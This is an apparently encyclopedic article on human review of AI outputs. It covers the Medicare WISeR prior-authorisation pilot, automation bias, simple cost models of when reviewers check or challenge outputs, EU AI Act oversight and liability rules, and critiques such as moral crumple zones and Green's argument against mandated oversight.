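# Human review of AI outputs and the pressure to approve them

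## What the reviewer does, and what approving or challenging costs

In human review of AI outputs, a person must approve what an AI system produces before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report, or a programmer accepts AI-written code. Many laws require some form of this review. It is meant to catch the system's mistakes, but the reviewer must be able to spot a mistake and find it worth the effort to object, which is often more work than approving.

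Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has been running a large trial of this arrangement since January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, requires advance approval for 13 services in six states. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* follows one patient, Bill Curry, who raises cattle in Oklahoma and had been driving two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. On one of those trips, in February, he learned that he now needed approval for the injection.

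Requests like his go to a private technology company. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the company's AI makes an initial decision, and a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails the coverage criteria before the company refuses it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if the request is urgent. The guide doesn't require the same review before an approval, so the clinician protects only against wrongful refusals.

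Suppose a clinician at such a company has a queue of files, and the software recommends a refusal for each one. The clinician can confirm a refusal with a click, but disagreeing means reading the records, forming a view, writing down the reasons and perhaps defending them to a supervisor, while the queue grows. If the refusal was wrong, somebody like Curry suffers most of the harm.

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns a share of the savings from refusals that stand, and it loses that payment if an appeal overturns the refusal. CMS also audits for accuracy and can cut the pay of companies that do badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that requested records on the pilot, still sees a financial incentive to deny care, and adds that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them. Both descriptions of the money can be right, since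 the company loses its payment only if somebody contests the refusal and wins. CMS's payment rules give the company this incentive but attach no money to the individual clinician, so whether she feels the pressure depends on how her employer rates and pays her.

The early results also don't show whether the clinicians catch anything. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports, citing a research letter in JAMA, that use of the targeted services fell by about 20% relative to other states in the first six months. The researchers could not tell how much of the missing care was wasteful and how much legitimate.

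### The terms

The clinician in this story is a *reviewer*, the person who must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. A *challenge* is any action she takes that stops, changes or questions the output, including sending the file to a colleague with a query. An *override* is a challenge that replaces the output with her own answer. "Approve" here always refers to the AI's output, even in WISeR, where approving the output means refusing the patient.

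*Rubber-stamp approval* is approval without a check that could have led to a different answer. Speed alone doesn't prove it, because some outputs take only a glance to check. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driving broke the law. A clinician who spends four minutes scrolling through a patient's file before approving an AI's output has still rubber-stamped it if nothing she could have found there would have changed her mind.

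*Automation bias* means relying too much on automated output. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong output, and *omission errors*, in which she misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had medical students prescribe with software that sometimes gave false warnings and sometimes missed real dangers. Students made a commission error when they dropped a safe medicine because of a false warning, and an omission error when they prescribed a dangerous one because no warning appeared. They made more of both errors with the faulty software than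 without it.

Some people follow bad advice even after looking at every piece of information that contradicts it, an effect Lyell and colleagues describe as "looking but not seeing". The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. The research therefore doesn't support putting these errors down to laziness or inexperience. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as a tendency of individuals, but they warn that the risk of accidents and errors can rise when organisations, too, favour a system's output despite contradictory information.

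Rubber-stamping and automation bias often occur together, but they are different problems and need different remedies. A clinician who thinks the software is bad may still approve its output because she has thirty more files and a deadline. She is rubber-stamping, and a training course on the limits of AI won't help her. Another clinician may read every page and still persuade herself that the software is right, because automation bias leads her to give its answer too much weight.

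The review described so far happens before an AI's output takes effect. People also monitor AI systems afterwards, and "human oversight" covers both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers: real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient; systemic oversight, where a designer looks across many cases for signs that the system is getting worse; and compliance oversight, where an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. CMS's audits of the WISeR companies belong with the later kinds of monitoring. An auditor who finds a pattern of bad refusals may get the system fixed, but only after those patients have gone without treatment. The auditor also examines many cases at once, with no single patient waiting, while the reviewer handles one file and one recommendation at a time and puts her own name on the result.

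### A small model of the reviewer's choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. In it, the reviewer weighs the downsides for herself, measured in any convenient unit, such as minutes, money or trouble with her boss.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | share of AI outputs that are wrong | varies |
| d | chance that a check finds the error, if there is one | 0.6 |
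| k | cost of making a check | 0.2 |
| A | reviewer's personal cost of approving a wrong output | 10 |
| D | reviewer's personal cost of challenging a right output | 5 |
| c | cost of filing a challenge, right or wrong | 1 |

Start with the decision to check. A reviewer who approves without looking pays A whenever the output is wrong, which comes to e·A on average. A reviewer who checks pays k every time, plus c for each error she finds and challenges, plus A for each error she misses. Subtract one from the other, and checking pays for her when

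e·d·(A − c) > k.

With the numbers in the table, the reviewer is better off checking only if e, the share of outputs that are wrong, exceeds 0.2 / (0.6 × 9), or 3.7%.

Now suppose she has looked, or has a hunch, and puts the chance that this output is wrong at p. Approving costs her p·A on average. Challenging costs c for certain, plus D if the output turns out to have been right, which has a chance of 1 − p. Challenging is the cheaper choice once

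p > (D + c) / (A + D).

That fraction, here 6/15 or 40%, is her *challenge threshold*, the level of suspicion at which objecting becomes worth it. If her suspicion is 30%, she approves despite having a real worry.

But A includes only the harm a wrong approval does to the reviewer. If the full harm, including harm to the patient and everybody else, is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the right challenge threshold is 6/105, about 5.7%, and checking is worthwhile as soon as 0.34% of outputs are wrong. Even without bias or bad character, then, she keeps quiet when her suspicion is between 5.7% and 40%, and doesn't check when the error rate is between 0.34% and 3.7%, although everyone else would want her to speak up in the first case and check in the second.

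Suppose the AI improves and the share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 1%. At 5%, a check is worth 0.27 to the reviewer and costs her 0.2, so she checks. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong; she catches 30 and the other 20 take effect. At 1%, a check is worth only about 0.05 to her, so she stops checking. All 10 wrong outputs then take effect, though checking would have stopped 6 of them. A check would still be worth 0.59 to everyone together, nearly three times its cost.

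Improving the AI can increase the number of errors that get past the reviewer if the error rate falls just below the threshold at which she checks. At an error rate of 4%, she checks, and 16 wrong outputs per thousand get past her. If the rate falls to 3.5%, she stops checking and all 35 get past her, more than twice as many.

The first formula favours checking because it ignores false alarms, in which a check makes a sound output look wrong. If checking does this to two in every hundred sound outputs, and she challenges them, her break-even error rate rises from 3.7% to 5.8%. The break-even rate for everyone else rises to only about 0.54%.

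### How the published models compare

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contains the closest published formula to the checking formula above. It models a worker choosing whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. The worker's gain from verifying is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times what she gains by correcting it (net of the work of redoing the task), minus the effort of verifying. This has the same structure as the checking formula, but with more terms. The employer has a different stake in the outcome: in the paper's worked example, the difference between success and failure is 26 units for the institution and only 14 for the worker. The paper shows that, even when nobody is biased or misinformed, tiny differences in a worker's ability to verify can tip her from checking the AI's work to passing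 it on unchecked, and a better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output.

The sudden drop at the threshold disappears in a more realistic model, where a reviewer can check a bit less instead of stopping altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed the error shrinks steadily with time. In this model, a well-informed worker gradually checks less as the AI improves, and the share of all outputs that contain an error she misses stays constant until the AI is good enough not to check at all. That share is about 0.85% when finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600.

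Lijo's worker, though, treats the whole 600 minutes as her own problem. If she feels only a tenth of it, 60 minutes, the same formula puts her break-even point at 10%, so she lets errors through in up to one output in ten and believes she is doing the job correctly. Lijo also ran an experiment in which reviewers checked either everything or nothing and switched near the break-even point, but the reviewers were all AIs, so it is weak evidence of how abruptly a tired clinician would switch.

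The reviewer also doesn't know the error rate, e, so she acts on the rate she believes in. If she thinks the system errs 1% of the time when it actually errs 5% of the time, she will stop checking just as she would if the rate were 1%. She can only find out the true rate by checking. Under the statistical rule that Lijo applies, she needs about 80 checked outputs in a row with no error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.7%, the level that matters to her. She needs nearly 900 to be as confident that it is below 0.34%, the level that matters to everyone else.

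*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) has the model closest to the challenge threshold. In it, a decision-maker such as a judge chooses between a safe action and a risky one after an algorithm recommends one of them. The textbook rule is to compare the harm from each possible mistake and act once the danger passes a certain probability. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty that applies only when the judge departs from the recommendation *and* turns out to be wrong. The penalty may come from an audit, a public backlash, or ordinary loss aversion, with the recommendation as the point from which the judge measures losses. In each case, the judge follows the algorithm more than the facts warrant and wastes information that she has and the algorithm lacks.

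Their distinction helps to split D into two parts. Suppose that 2 of the 5 units in the example are the ordinary cost of stopping an output that was fine, and the other 3 are the penalty for contradicting the AI. Removing the penalty lowers the challenge threshold from 40% to 25%, with no change in the reviewer's ability or the AI's quality.

### Not looking, and not speaking up

The two formulas describe different failures. A reviewer may not look at the output and so never learn that it is wrong, or she may look, suspect that it is wrong, and say nothing. Both cases appear in the log as an approval with her name beside it.

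Reviewers in the same office can lack the time to notice errors and face pressure not to correct them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and human advisers had the authority to overrule it. The EDPS reports that the advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Lighter caseloads would have helped advisers notice bad classifications, but not change them where managers forbade it. The EDPS also describes operators who hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, which is almost exactly the cost D.

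Reviewers also have less reason to look for errors they won't report. Suppose that a check finds six in ten errors, but that in half of those cases the reviewer is only 30% sure, which is below her threshold, so she doesn't report them. The useful value of d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and checking is now worthwhile only if more than 7.4% of outputs are wrong. An organisation that sees its reviewers skimming may think they are careless, when they have correctly learned that half of what they find isn't worth raising.

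*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on software teams whose reviewers approve AI-written code, also treats skimming as a cost-benefit decision. It argues that skimming is rational even for someone who means to be careful if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, and that telling reviewers to take more care "treats attention as a personality trait". It cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the AI's output when checking took less effort (a lower k in the model) or when an error had visibly greater consequences (a higher A).

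### What moves each cost

Law mainly affects A and D, and the same body of law can raise both. A goes up if a court makes the reviewer or her employer pay for the harm from a wrong output she approved. D goes up if a court treats departing from the AI as careless.

Workload mainly affects k. Time spent on one file is taken from the next, so k is higher for a check at the end of a long queue than at the start of a short one. Targets and paperwork also raise c when only a challenge needs a form.

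Blame at work changes A and D without any court, through reprimands, audits and performance ratings. If a strict manager doubles the penalty for every mistake, A goes from 10 to 20 and D from 5 to 10. The reviewer then checks at error rates down to about 1.8%, instead of 3.7%, but her challenge threshold only falls from 40% to 37%. Raising both penalties gets her to check more but does very little to make her challenge, because the challenge threshold depends mostly on the ratio between them.

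Skill raises d and usually lowers k, since an expert knows where to look. A skilled reviewer can also more often move from "something is odd here" to "this is wrong", so she clears her threshold more often even if the threshold doesn't change. The error rate e depends mostly on the provider, the organisation that builds the system, but the deployer, the organisation that uses it, also affects e by choosing which cases to give the system.

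There are five views on which of these consequences matters most. Defenders of personal responsibility hold that a named reviewer who answers for the decision will check it properly, because she would suffer for a wrong approval. Critics reply that organisations put reviewers there to take the blame, in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where a person answers for a system over which she had little control. Patient-safety researchers worry that punishment teaches people to hide mistakes, and many of them favour a *just culture*, which punishes recklessness but not honest error. People who study *high-reliability organisations*, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, would rather make it easy to challenge a decision, so that a junior person with a modest doubt can stop the work without suffering for it if the doubt proves unfounded. A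 fifth group thinks approving is usually the right answer, because a good system is wrong less often than the person who would overrule it.

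## The case for a named reviewer who answers for the decision

People look harder for mistakes when they will suffer the consequences themselves, which is the first reason to name a reviewer. In the earlier example, the reviewer stopped checking too soon and kept serious doubts to herself because she felt only a tenth of the harm from a wrong approval. If she felt all of it, she would check and object whenever everyone else wanted her to.

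Naming a reviewer matters because people who share a responsibility can each leave it to the others. A refusal may pass through a software company, a supervisor and a clinician, and each can assume someone else checked it. The clinician who signs it knows that she will have to answer for it. She may also have more to lose than money, since she needs her licence and reputation to keep working.

The person affected by the decision also needs a named reviewer. A patient who is refused an injection wants to know who refused it and why, and wants that person to be able to reconsider. He can't question software at a hearing or report it to a medical board. Even if the software were more accurate than the clinician, he would have a fair complaint if nobody took responsibility for its answer.

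Careful defenders of this view would hold a reviewer responsible for a decision only if she had the time, knowledge and authority to refuse it, because they don't want to punish people for errors they had no chance of catching. EU law takes a similar approach, though it does more to give reviewers that power than to assign them responsibility.

### The laws that require a person

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its oversight rules cover the "high-risk" ones, such as systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying"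 on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to override an output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control, according to *Article 14 human oversight*.

Under Article 26, a deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Both articles put their duties on organisations, and neither makes the individual overseer answerable for an error she misses. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who this person is or how anyone will enforce the requirement.

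Bauer (2026) stresses in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, so having somebody present isn't enough. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites draft Commission guidelines under which adding a reviewer who can't in fact overturn a system's output doesn't take that system out of the high-risk class. He also notes that this will be hard to police, because a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether she would have caught a mistake.

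These duties are not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a new regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit, education and health insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again.

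If a system is already on the market when the Act's start date for it arrives, the Act applies only if the provider later changes the design significantly, though Legal 500 notes a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring tool for years without Article 14 applying to it.

The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support it. Deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that their overseers are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

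Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for decisions that the person consents to, that are necessary for a contract, or that a law authorises with safeguards. An organisation can try to avoid this restriction by having an employee make the final decision, which gives it a reason to appoint a reviewer whether or not the reviewer does anything useful.

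The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a lending decision is automated if it rests decisively on the score, even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. A bank therefore can't rely on a loan officer's signature if she just follows the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, and they add that an outsider can almost never prove whether a human really made the decision.

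They also find a gap in the AI Act. A provider can declare that its system isn't high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides this itself, and no authority checks the decision before the system goes on sale. Promising human review can therefore exempt a system from the rules meant to make that review work, even though automation bias can affect a person when the system is only meant to support her.

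Britain's data protection law now has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions without any human, provided that people can contest the result and get a human to intervene.

Several American states have written rules for health insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, doesn't let an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional has to decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review such denials and use independent judgement. Like the WISeR rules, these laws require a clinician for denials but not for approvals.

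### Who pays when the review fails

These laws provide for a person to review the decision. Liability law determines whether she or her employer also has a financial reason to look for errors, and the EU has moved liability away from the AI system's user and towards its maker.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a presumption of fault against AI operators for a broad range of damage (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*). Bauer reports that the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and plans no successor. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective products, now including software, without the victim having to prove negligence. It also lets courts presume a defect, or its link to the harm, where technical complexity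 makes proof too difficult.

Users of AI can still be liable under each country's ordinary negligence rules, but the EU has no common rule that makes them pay. Someone who favors a named reviewer might well have chosen to create such a rule.

### What the user does under each rule

De Chiara and colleagues built a model to work out which arrangement is better. In it, a developer decides how much to spend on making the AI accurate, and a user decides whether to follow the AI's advice. The user can choose a safe option, which brings her nothing, or a risky one, which brings a gain but sometimes harms other people.

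In an invented example, an engineer could use a cheaper design for a footbridge. She gains 10 if she uses it, but it has a 30% chance of failing, which would do 50 of harm. The expected harm of 15 exceeds the gain of 10, so without more information she should keep to the safe design.

She then consults an AI. In the model, the AI's reliability is the probability that it works from sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. An AI that is 80% reliable is therefore right 90% of the time, because half of its hallucinations happen to be correct.

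If the AI advises against the cheap design, she drops it. If the AI recommends it, she can pay for a check, which has a 60% chance of exposing an unreliable output and never flags a reliable one. The check doesn't tell her whether the bridge would stand. If it exposes a hallucination, she is back to the 30% she started with, so she returns to the safe design and avoids an expected loss of 5.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | AI 80% reliable | AI 95% reliable |
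|---|---|---|
| Favourable recommendations | 660 | 690 |
| Of these, unreliable | 100 | 25 |
| Unreliable ones that checks expose | 60 | 15 |
| Total saved, at 5 each | 300 | 75 |
| Value of a check, per favourable recommendation | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The last row assumes *operator liability*, under which the user pays for the harm. The authors' formulas for this case reduce to

value of a check = m · u · (qH − V),

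where m is the chance that a check exposes an unreliable output, u is the share of favourable recommendations that are unreliable, q is the prior chance of harm, H is the harm and V is the gain. At 80% reliability, that is 0.6 × 0.152 × 5.

If a check costs 0.2, the engineer checks at 80% reliability but stops at about 91%. More failures then get through, as in the earlier model of the reviewer. Six bad designs per thousand decisions go ahead at 90% reliability, when she still checks, and 12 go ahead at 92%, when she doesn't. Unlike the reviewer, the engineer bears the whole harm, so she stops only when checks cost more than they save for everybody. De Chiara and colleagues show that this holds generally in their model, where operator liability gives the user the right reasons both to check and to act.

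Under *developer liability*, the developer pays for a failure whenever the user followed its AI's recommendation. The engineer gains 10 every time she goes ahead and pays for none of the failures. A check can only give her a reason to forgo that gain, so it is worth nothing to her. If a court could later find out what the check revealed, checking leaves her worse off, because she would lose her protection if she went ahead despite a bad result.

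Reputation can restore some of the incentive to check. Suppose the engineer would also lose 40 in reputation if the bridge failed, a loss nobody else can bear for her. Under developer liability, she would then check, at a cost of 0.2, until the AI reached about 78% reliability. Counting both the harm and her lost reputation, checking is worthwhile up to about 97%, so between those two levels she skips checks she should make. She would also use and check an AI too unreliable to be worth using at all, because somebody else would pay for most of the harm.

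### Why the user shouldn't always pay

So far the model supports making the user pay for harm. That result can change when the developer also chooses how much to spend on accuracy. Users in the model can't see that spending, so the developer can't charge more for a better system. If only the user pays for harm, the user is careful, but the developer gains nothing from improving the AI and so spends nothing on it.

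De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that operator liability can be the better rule only if it makes users check when checking is worthwhile. Once the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, the developer should be liable, because that at least gives it a reason to improve the system further. The best rule may therefore change as the technology does. This is a problem for anyone who wants reviewers to be permanently responsible, since the economic argument for it weakens with every improvement in the AI.

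People who are better at checking can end up with a worse AI under developer liability. In the footbridge example, one more percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.075 in expected damages per decision if nobody checks, but only 0.03 if the user checks, because her checks already catch 60% of the hallucinations. A better starting technology can also leave everyone worse off under developer liability, because users may stop checking while their checks are still worth having.

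The conflict disappears if users can see how accurate the AI is. They would then pay more for a better system, and operator liability would give both sides the right incentives. So publishing reliable accuracy figures could do more for the named-reviewer view than raising penalties on reviewers.

A compromise would be to make the user liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. This gets more people to check, but the check can be a rubber stamp. If a court can establish that she checked but not what she found, and she has little reputation at stake, she will pay for the check, ignore the result and go ahead. At 80% reliability, she spends 0.2 to escape expected damages of about 2.3.

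The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the same user gets the gain, makes the check and pays for the harm. That matters a great deal for human review, because in a company these are usually different people. If a patient sues, the employer may pay, and that cost, like the savings in WISeR, affects the clinician only through how her employer treats her. The employer might give her more time per file, or it might just discipline her when something goes wrong.

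The safe option in the model also carries no risk, since an engineer who rejects the AI's advice only forgoes a gain of 10. But a doctor who departs from a correct AI recommendation may harm her patient and have to defend that choice in court. Experiments with mock jurors have tested how they judge doctors in this position. If doctors can be held liable for challenging the AI as well as for approving its advice, liability no longer pushes them only towards caution.

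### A duty to stay aware of a bias

Another problem, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that the AI Act tries to address how the reviewer thinks directly. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to keep people aware of this bias falls largely on the wrong party, and that a court would struggle to tell whether anyone had fulfilled that duty.

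Tiredness, workload, poor training, the social environment and a badly designed screen can all contribute to automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the rest, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control. Otherwise a provider might only add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, while the deployer gives each reviewer twice as many files as she can read.

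Proving that the bias affected a particular decision is harder still. One wrong approval shows very little, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating a company's review process as an experiment would cost too much for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and time stamps for signs that the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

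Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider treats its hiring system as fair if every group is selected at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the provider's measure, the reviewer should object. But the deployer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. If the reviewer approves the list, a court can't easily decide whether she gave in to automation bias or made a reasonable judgement.

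Attempts to correct the bias can also go too far. A provider worried about Article 14 might show so many warnings that reviewers reject good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people it serves. Research on *algorithm aversion* has found that people sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that it is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier don't think anybody yet understands how this aversion interacts with the bias.

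Their own proposal is modest. They want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and to cover deployers as well as providers. The proposal could have some force, because a provider that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. It would also tie the law to whatever the research finds, including the finding that awareness doesn't help much.

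A supporter of named reviewers could reply that the law doesn't need to establish what anyone was thinking. Under plain operator liability, a court only has to find that using the AI caused harm, then make the user pay. This deals with the problem of proof when a bridge collapses, but it works less well for a job applicant who never learns that a system ranked her too low and a reviewer approved the ranking.

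Liability also does nothing to correct automation bias. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, it makes the engineer check more often, but each check still exposes only 60% of unreliable outputs. If automation bias is one reason she misses the other 40%, she needs to check better as well as more often. Experiments on accountability have examined whether pressure can improve checking, but her ability is a given in the economic argument for a named reviewer.

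## The case that reviewers are there to take the blame

The economic case for a named reviewer depends on her being able to do something about a bad output. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines people who were blamed for failures they could do very little about. A car's crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human instead absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

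Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose, so her argument is more modest than the charge that organisations hire reviewers as scapegoats. She only has to show that people's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control was.

### Air France Flight 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Normally, the plane's computers overrule any move by the pilot that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the oncoming air too steeply to hold the plane up. If the computers lose information they need, the plane switches to a mode in which the pilots fly without that protection.

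Ice crystals blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot can't work without airspeed, so the plane changed modes and sounded an alarm. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, and the nose rose. A synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the crew had enough height and time to do it, but the pilot pulled back again.

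The design of the cockpit made the mistake hard to notice. A pilot couldn't feel through his own stick what his colleague was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle of the wings to the air should have been about 3 degrees. It reached 41, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and everybody on board died.

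French investigators blamed several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces part of this to the way regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification standards she cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had handed over control, so under those standards only the pilots could have failed. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flight hours in Airbus planes,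 watching the systems more than flying by hand, so they had little practice at the manual flying they had to do once the autopilot handed over.

Operators don't always get the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. A reviewer of AI outputs usually can't say the same, because she saw the output and could have objected instead of approving it. That makes her easier to blame than a Therac-25 technician.

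Elish picked famous accidents and studied how the public and the press assigned blame, so her paper can't show how often this happens or what courts do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), citing research by Ryan Calo, reports that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed or deployed them.

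### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the federal investigators' preliminary report, which Elish cites, the software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled it. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver.

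When Elish wrote, nobody knew whether prosecutors would bring those charges. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that they later charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of probation.

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks the driver's inattention was predictable, because people who passively watch a reliable system stop paying attention. Defenders of personal responsibility can fairly reply that she needed no special expertise to watch a road and didn't face the contradictory alarms that confused the crew of Flight 447. But this only shows that she shared the fault. It doesn't explain why prosecutors charged her and nobody who had decided to disable the brakes and rely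 on her attention instead.

The case also gives reason to doubt that personal consequences will keep reviewers alert. Few reviewers will ever have more to lose from a missed error than this driver did. One crash can't prove this, but it fits the earlier model, in which even a very large penalty does little to keep reviewers alert if they believe the system almost never fails.

However, pilots and safety drivers monitor a machine while it runs instead of approving its actions in advance. The argument needs cases from offices, where people have time to read before they act.

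### Green's argument against requiring oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that they all rely on the untested assumption that people can do this.

The argument's first premise is that reviewers mostly can't correct an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The right to override an algorithm therefore doesn't help much if people accept its wrong outputs and reject its right ones.

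Many policies also ask reviewers to understand the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an output more even when it was wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two later experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI, and its wrong advice affected their judgements. A deeper difficulty, Green argues, is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to say when its predictions are wrong, which is harder than making their own predictions.

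The evidence on judges is less clear than Green makes it sound. He calls their overrides detrimental, but he also says these risk tools leave out things a judge has to consider, so a judge who departs from the score may have a good reason. The racial gap is much harder to defend. Green's premise describes what usually happens, and it has exceptions. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

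Green's second premise is that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because if the score changes no sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

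In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe the same habit in companies and research papers. Like "greenwashing", humanwashing presents a product in the best light. It does so by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does or whether it helps.

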